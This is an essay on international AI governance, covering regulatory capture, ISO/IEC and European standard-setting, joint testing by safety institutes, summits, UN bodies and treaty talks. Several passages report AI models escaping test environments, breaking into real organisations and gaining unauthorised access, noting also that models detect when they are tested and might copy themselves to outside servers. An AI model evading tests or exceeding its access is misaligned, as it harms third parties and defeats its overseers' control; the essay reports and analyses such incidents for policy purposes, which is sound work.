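Critics have long suspected that established companies want safety rules because the rules will hurt their competitors. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

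The same compliance costs burden a small company more than a large one. If tests, audits and security for a frontier model cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Legislators try to avoid this by exempting small firms. California applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so those duties don't apply to a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model.

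But exemptions of this kind protect firms only while they stay small. A newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier has to train a very large model and may have to meet the full requirements soon afterwards. Developers of open-weight models could face a harder problem under a licensing system, because they cannot promise to control a model after release. Delangue told the Security Council that the greatest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few companies and everyone else. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this argument because it distributes open models. According to the Reuters report on Chronicle.lu, it also used a Chinese model in July to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

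OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Meta declined to sign the European code, which suggests that safety rules don't reliably protect large companies. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that rules can favor companies that already do what they require. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 act partly because it would make other companies do what Anthropic already did. The act costs such a company little and its less careful rivals more, so it serves that company's interest, though it may still be good policy.

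### Capture or necessary expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who get most of their information from one industry may come to see its problems the way its companies do.

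The usual reply is that rules written without developers' expertise would fail, and the history of the AI Act partly supports this. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so they fitted the draft badly, and legislators had to add rules for them later. OpenAI's 2022 paper pointed to this real feature of the technology, but it also asked for a classification that would save OpenAI money. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a brief with more than 50 experts and institutions. They argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own and that developers should not be able to pass responsibility to their customers. The final act partly accommodated both sides.

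Better evidence could show whether companies influence the rules through regulatory capture or because officials need their expertise. Comparing published, dated drafts with submissions from companies and independent experts would show which changes followed a company's request and whether the experts had asked for the same ones. Changes that only the affected companies wanted, and that cut their costs without making a test more accurate, would point to capture. Records of delayed or withdrawn models would show whether a rule had ever made a large developer do something expensive that it had not already planned. If public testing bodies gain enough experience that officials no longer need the companies' knowledge, and the rules still follow the companies' own policies, expertise would be a poor explanation.

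The evidence so far shows that AI companies have strongly influenced particular provisions, but not that a united industry controls the rules. The companies oppose one another, and the American government has rejected the global rules that some of them requested. Their expertise also justifies their influence over some parts of a rule better than others. Developers know how a model can fail and which tests might reveal it, so regulators should consult them on both. How much risk the public should accept is not a technical question, yet the Seoul commitments, the European code and the California act all let the developer make the initial decision. The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing there, and a regulator could answer it by setting the acceptable level of risk itself.

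## How technical standards are made and gain legal force

Technical standards supply many of the details that laws and company policies on AI often leave open, such as how to run a test or what records to keep. Standards are voluntary when a committee publishes them, but trade law, European product law and purchasing contracts can make them hard to ignore. So far, the AI standards with the most legal force cover management procedures and ordinary AI products, and do little about the dangers of frontier models.

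### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, and others, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), are private.

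The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It requires an AI policy, people responsible for it, risk assessments and regular internal audits. The standard applies to both a hospital that buys a chatbot and the company that built it, and it sets no limit on what a model may do.

SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019, according to a history by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). In April 2020 it approved a justification study, which ISO requires before work on a management standard can begin. That October it approved the project plan and gave the drafting to a working group. The final draft came out in September 2023 and the standard on 18 December 2023, more than four years after SC 42 set up the advisory group and over three years after it approved the project. OpenAI released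 both ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the project's approval and the standard's publication.

A national body, another committee or a partner organisation can propose a new standard. At a meeting in Versailles, for example, the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) asked its manager to open a twelve-week ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application, which a working group had recommended. It also supported a Korean expert as project editor. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained, but the ballot went ahead. Under ISO's rules, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a committee of this size at least five of them must promise to supply experts.

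Those experts write the text in a working group and revise it as national bodies send in comments. The national bodies then vote on a full draft, and usually on a final draft as well. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count. If 36 participating members vote and nobody else does, 24 approvals would meet the first condition, but the second allows at most nine objections, so the draft needs 27 approvals.

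### Who votes and who drafts

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 48 participating members in SC 42, up from 31 at the end of 2020. At that time the committee also had 16 observing members, which can comment but have no duty to vote. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also writes AI standards and has 194 member states.

Attendance at the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, gives a rough idea of the regional balance. Of the 28 participating countries listed for its May 2024 plenary, 14 were European, eight Asian and two African, and Brazil was the only one from Latin America. The leadership of SC 42 is similarly uneven. In November 2024 its chair and manager came from the American national body, and Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China led its five main working groups. The only African officer came from South Africa, through a partner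 committee, and no officers came from Latin America.

Each participating country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as that of the United States. But countries vote late, when most of the text is settled. A country has more influence if it can send experts to the working group for several years. ISO does not pay these experts. Their employers usually do, which favours large companies and the countries where those companies are based.

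National committees decide how each country will vote. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin among the participants in the American committee. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that China's equivalent drew more than 400 representatives of government, industry and academia to a three-day meeting in December 2025. Few developing countries could assemble a tenth as many.

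Nationality can also be a poor guide to experts' interests, so it is useful to know their employers too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) pointed out that SC 42's chair, whom the American body had nominated, was a vice-president of Futurewei, a research arm of the Chinese company Huawei, though ISO requires chairs to be neutral and the chair cannot decide a ballot.

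### How trade law and contracts add pressure

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives international standards a legal weight that ISO alone could not. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory product rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A rule that follows the international standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. A government that departs from the standard may have to defend its choice before a WTO panel.

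In 2002, Peru used an international food standard to win a WTO case against the European Union. The Union had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although the standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier. Peru exported a Pacific species, and the Union changed its rule after losing. The agreement Peru relied on, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, binds more than 160 members, so most of the countries under pressure to follow a standard from SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, have no participating vote in that committee.

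The pressure is weaker for frontier AI than for sardines because the agreement covers goods. It applies to a robot or a medical device that contains AI, but developers mostly sell access to frontier models over the internet, which trade law would probably treat as a service. Enforcement has also weakened. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

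Procurement can also give standards force, without a trade dispute. Another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement, calls on public buyers in its member economies to use international standards in their technical specifications where appropriate. Private buyers can require a standard without a treaty. If a bank accepts only suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even a software company that dislikes the standard has to get certified or lose the sale. The bank may see the certificate as a quick way to screen bidders, but it shows only that an auditor has checked the supplier's procedures.

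### The European standards

European law creates a stronger incentive. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. As the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it requests each standard from recognised private bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts it. The Commission then assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Union's Official Journal.

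From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A company may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method satisfies the law, so most will find the standard cheaper and safer.

An international standard does not automatically qualify under the AI Act. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and judged it unsuitable for the act's rules on quality management, partly because the two define risk differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, in practice often on an organisation's own objectives, while the act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could satisfy ISO's definition by managing its chance of being sued, yet neglect people whom its system wrongly rejects for jobs. If another country brought a trade complaint, the Union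 could cite this difference to argue that the international standard was inappropriate.

JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard, and it finished late. The Commission made its first request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The committee missed both deadlines. Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who has edited several ISO documents on AI, blames the delay on a tight schedule given the complexity of the work, the search for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered.

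In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on an exceptional shortcut. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft approved at the public enquiry can skip the formal vote. Comments received during the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. This saves months, but if a small organisation finds a serious mistake, the standard may still be published with the mistake in it.

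The first harmonised standard under the act, EN 18286, covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The other harmonised standards were still under development that month.

The delay also changed the law. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery to August 2028. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards among the reasons. A committee of volunteers and company employees therefore helped delay a law passed by elected legislators, perhaps without anyone intending to.

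None of this yet covers frontier models themselves. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI. It instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

### The dispute over who writes them

Critics of JTC 21 doubt that private committees should decide how to protect fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about secrecy and the dominance of large technology companies. It found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society (Kroet 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

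The Commission cited a different result from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The figures are hard to reconcile. The questionnaire covered only the experts who answered it, and some "independents" may be consultants. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

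The Commission argues that drafting needs people who know the technology, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own advisory groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to banning company experts, but a much weaker objection to publishing their names and employers. The Commission also funds some groups that can counterbalance company influence. For example, it gives the European consumer association ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for standards work on all subjects. A small-business association also leads the group that drafted EN 18286.

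The European Ombudsman, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a larger reform, in which the university's academics would keep the existing process for matters such as making products work together and add a second track with the Commission presiding over the drafting. The second track would suit any standard that must set an acceptable level of harm.

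### Joint tests by the safety institutes

A standard for testing frontier models needs tests that give comparable results in different laboratories. Government institutes have worked on this together since November 2024, when Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and fits the group's technical work, which does not include licensing or banning models.

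The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. Members tested the same model using two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, then compared notes and debugged the code together. They focused more on how differences in method affected the results than on the model's scores.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, published in February 2025. Participants tested how well models follow safety rules in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards worked better in some than in others. They also found that human and AI graders sometimes disagreed. A model that passes in English can therefore still be unsafe in another language, and an AI grader may miss the problem.

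The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The main purpose was again to improve the tests, because an agent's score depends heavily on how the tester sets up the task.

The number of attempts a test allows can determine whether a model may be released. Suppose an agent breaks into a test server in 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. One that allows ten and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but if the laboratories test for different countries, the same rule against releasing models that score above 50% would ban the agent in one country and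 allow it in the other.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since begun to write down what its members agree on. In July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul, it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document whose guidance begins with defining what an evaluation is for and choosing suitable tests. Such a document has no legal force, but the institutes can revise it whenever they agree to.

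### What standards can do for frontier AI

Standards for management procedures came first partly because they do not depend on accurate measurement. They can require a company to name a responsible person, keep records and investigate failures, but compliance does not show that a particular model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and in 2026 it disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models break into three organisations. An auditor of management procedures would not normally find an open internet connection in one test among many thousands.

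A standard that told developers how to measure dangerous capabilities would be more useful, but also much harder to write well. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for tests that are reproducible and let others verify compliance objectively. Tests of frontier models often fall short, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and scores change with the number of attempts or the available tools. If the standard included the exact test questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

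Committees are also slow. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave). InDiplomacy (2026) reports that SC 42 was to discuss it in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 250 experts from over 35 countries. If the work took three years, the standard would appear in 2029. A list of approved tests could be obsolete by then, though rules on how to document a test probably would not be.

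SC 42 should standardise what changes slowly: definitions, the format of incident reports, the logs a developer must keep, and the details that must accompany a test score, such as the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. The safety institutes could maintain the tests and replace them as models improve. A law or treaty could refer to both the standards and the tests, and name a public body to decide when a new test takes effect.

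This arrangement would give a small group of institutes a lot of power. SC 42 is slower, but it has far more member countries, including China, whose experts already draft AI standards there alongside Americans. Poorer countries would have little reason to trust the institutes' results without a say in which tests are chosen and probably some testing capacity of their own.

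## What summits and United Nations talks have produced

Standards committees can specify how to test a model, but only governments can make the tests compulsory. Since 2023 governments have discussed this at summits, at the United Nations and in two sets of treaty talks. The most widely signed texts require very little of their signatories, and the countries that matter most have not signed the more demanding ones.

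### How negotiators agree on a text

The host government or a chair usually writes the first draft of an international text. Delegations propose changes, and the chair puts disputed words in square brackets until somebody gives way. Many texts pass by consensus, meaning that no delegation formally objects, so one government can block a sentence on its own by continuing to object.

The risk of an objection grows quickly with the number of delegations. If each has a 2% chance of objecting to a sentence, independently of the others, ten delegations will all accept it about 82% of the time. The treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons has 128 parties, which would all accept the sentence only about 8% of the time. Real objections are not independent, since allies often object together and governments trade concessions, so the true figures will differ.

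Negotiators can keep a disputed sentence by weakening it. They can replace a promise to act with a recognition that acting would be useful, add "as appropriate", or leave the hard part to a later meeting. The Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, contains several such phrases. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories "recognize the value of" stronger incident reporting, and developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

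In one sentence of the Paris call, published copies differ by a single word that can matter. The Dutch copy and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) list verification among the urgent priorities. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification" but is otherwise identical in that sentence.

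An agreement can be both broad and strong. Governments can win over objectors with money or longer deadlines, as they did in the ozone treaties. But such bargains take years, and a summit host that wants many signatures by the closing day has a few months at most.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign the same text, the Bletchley Declaration. In all, 28 countries and the European Union signed it (Dawn, *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*). According to the UK government, they agreed that substantial risks could arise from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from problems in controlling it. They promised to identify shared risks and to build their own national policies, "collaborating as appropriate" (IT-Online, *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI*, 2023). Each government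 could decide for itself whether its existing policy was enough. The summit's most lasting result was the international scientific report on AI safety that it started, which Yoshua Bengio chairs.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two government texts. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, a general call for cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusion. Twenty-seven countries and the Union signed a more specific ministers' statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that its signatories agreed a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The signatories also intended to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

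The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. France had widened the agenda to include jobs, the environment and access to AI. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories recognised a need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues". China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused, as reported in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

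Britain and the United States had different complaints. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British spokesperson who found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If France had added clearer rules on global governance to satisfy Britain, it might have hardened American opposition.

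The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments and organisations. India had organised the summit around spreading AI's benefits, and the declaration's initiatives were voluntary. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, and the focus moved from the dangers of frontier models towards access and development. The focus changed partly because the declarations needed consensus and partly because France and India, as hosts, chose their own subjects.

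### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has tried to separate scientific assessment from negotiation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society.

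The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the first members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

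Every year the Panel must produce a report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend any. It can report, for example, that AI agents escape from test environments more often than before, but it cannot recommend a law against testing them on connected machines. Its mandate also excludes military AI, which is a serious gap because armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else.

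The Dialogue meets once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so member states do not have to negotiate a joint text. The summary can therefore include proposals that some governments dislike, but no government has accepted any of them.

At the first meeting, in July 2026, the Panel presented its preliminary report. Secretary-General António Guterres also announced four initiatives, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, list:

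- an AI Child Safety Pledge
- a global network for building AI skills and institutions
- a Global Fund for AI
- an initiative on the environmental transparency of AI

A UN Secretary-General can announce a fund but cannot require governments to contribute. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, who campaign for AI rules based on human rights, see the UN's work as part of a growing international convergence. Only two states voted against the Panel, which gives their view some support, but one of them was the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

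### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer gave the diplomacy a more specific subject. On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual high-level week, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that named the problem directly. It mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories made three requests:

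- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

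Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the statement at its launch. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names: the Commission's president, Finland's president and prime minister, and one leader from each of the 19 other countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries a day later, probably by counting Finland twice. France was not on the launch list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also reported that it had not signed. The statement stayed open to other leaders, so later totals may be higher.

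The Call's signatories asked for mandatory testing, but they asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution. They did not say where the capability thresholds should lie or what states should do once they had convened. Press accounts made the Call sound stronger than it was. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as a demand for binding international oversight.

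Even so, the third request goes further than any summit text, because an institution that could verify compliance is a large part of what a treaty would need. The signatories' main weakness is that they have little direct authority over the developers. Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

### Singapore's convention and Britain's G20 plan

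Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an international body that would do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union does for networks and the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

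Balakrishnan did not present a draft, a list of duties or a timetable. He thought it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake, but he wanted clear limits on what autonomous systems can do. A framework convention suits that position because governments can join before they agree on the limits, though they may never agree on a protocol to set them.

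Britain chose a smaller forum, the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the group. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported in November that London still planned to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, which did not join the Call for Control or the Paris Call. But the group works by consensus and its communiqués are political statements, so even a successful presidency would produce only a declaration. Its members would have to negotiate any treaty separately.

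### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Canada's copy, from the same day, listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, with a note that the list was still changing. The Dutch list of 10 November had nine states and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI.

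OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Companies signed alongside governments, and some of the promises are fairly specific. Governments agree to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use".

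That last promise covers the stage when the break-ins happened. But developers can build a shutdown mechanism without saying when they would use it. The words "within their control" also exclude the most dangerous case, a model that has copied itself to someone else's servers.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The criticism is fair, since the declaration sets no deadlines, common limits on risk or penalties. It promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this adds nothing in countries that have no such standards.

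Few countries back both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both the Finnish launch list and the Dutch list. Together the lists cover 24 countries, about an eighth of the UN's membership.

### Guterres's one-year request

In late November, Guterres asked nations to establish within a year a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight to keep humanity in control (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 24 November 2026). He cannot compel member states to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

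A year would be enough for another declaration and perhaps the outline of a framework convention, but it is very short for a treaty with technical limits and inspections. The deadline falls near the end of Britain's G20 presidency, which could help if the two efforts supported each other. It could also lead governments to wait if they left the work in each forum to the other.

### The Council of Europe's convention

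The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, but countries outside Europe can also join the convention. Parties must make sure that AI systems within its scope respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, though the convention does not ban any itself.

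The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to focus on public bodies, while the European Union wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, the rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, including frontier AI developers, each party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Those measures could be much lighter than the rules for public authorities such as the police.

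The convention also has three exemptions. It does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with international law. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The last exemption is hard to apply to the break-ins of 2026. They happened during tests, but a test in which a model copies rows from a real company's database could interfere with the privacy of the people whose data it copies, which would bring the test back under the treaty. A government that wanted to avoid the question could probably find legal arguments for either side.

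The convention takes effect about three months after it receives the five ratifications it requires. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the European Union had all signed by early 2025, but as of September 2025, a year after the convention opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. Once it is in force, a conference of the parties will review how members carry it out, but the convention has no fines or court of its own.

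### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other arms. A ban would not limit the training of frontier models, but the talks are relevant because they have tested for more than a decade whether states can even agree to negotiate binding rules on AI.

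The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what the talks should aim for. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted governments to negotiate it within one year.

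Their attempt failed on 21 November after an all-night session. The 128 parties work by consensus, so the majority had to accept a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text.

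The talks can continue, and the new mandate does not rule out a treaty, but it lets any party block one again. The convention's members last adopted new restrictions on a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives after a war.

Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both bans are much stronger than anything consensus had allowed, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. This would be harder for frontier AI. The landmine ban still removed many mines without the great powers because dozens of other countries owned them. An AI treaty without the United States and China would limit almost nobody, unless its members controlled something the developers need, such as the machines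 that make advanced chips.

### What the texts oblige states to do

A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Call for Control or the Paris Call breaks no international law by doing nothing, though other signatories can criticise it and voters or journalists can cite its promise. States that have signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's convention have only a duty not to defeat its purpose. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 legally required the United Nations to set up and run the Panel, but it does not require any state to act on the Panel's findings.

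If a model being tested in one signatory country broke into a hospital's network in another, none of the declarations would oblige the first government to warn the second, admit inspectors or stop the test. Under the Paris Call, the two governments have promised to work on sharing such information but have agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A firmer duty could come from other rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models on its market to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

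Declarations can still be a step toward law. The promises companies made in Seoul resemble duties later included in the European code of practice and California's act, and the institutes governments set up around the first summits now test models before release. In each case, a government or legislature with authority over developers decided to go further. States would have to give some forum a mandate to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, and by early December 2026 they had not done so.

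## Why the United States and China find agreement difficult

A treaty on frontier AI would do little without the United States and China. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they set no limit on what developers may build. Washington thinks it would lose its lead by accepting a limit, and Beijing suspects that American security arguments are meant to hold China back. Neither can be sure that the other would keep its word.

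### Washington's case against global rules

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI instead of reining it in, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. Earlier that month he had called fears about AI a hoax (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Two days after the speech, hours before he hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Prosecutors can punish a company that breaks existing law, but usually only after the harm is done, and they have little power over a developer in China.

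The administration's main reason is competition. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with China, calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are using to break into computer systems. His argument is reasonable for foreign attacks, because a developer with the best model can find and repair software flaws before others exploit them. But a lead does not help with accidents at home, such as the break-ins disclosed in the summer.

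The United States accepts some cooperation. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But sharing testing methods does not require a government to stop a company from releasing a model that fails the tests.

### Beijing's call for human control

Xi told Trump in September that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their talks. Asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, though China would also keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

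China has made its own proposals. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. These proposals suit China's interests because many developing countries share its complaint about exclusion, and a headquarters in Shanghai would give China some influence over the organization's staff and agenda.

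"Human control" is also a very flexible demand, because it sets no limit on the size of a training run and specifies no test that a model must pass. If Beijing did propose a cap on the largest training runs, it would probably restrict American companies first, because they have far more compute. American officials therefore have reason to be cautious about China's motives, though a proposal that serves China's interests could still reduce a real danger.

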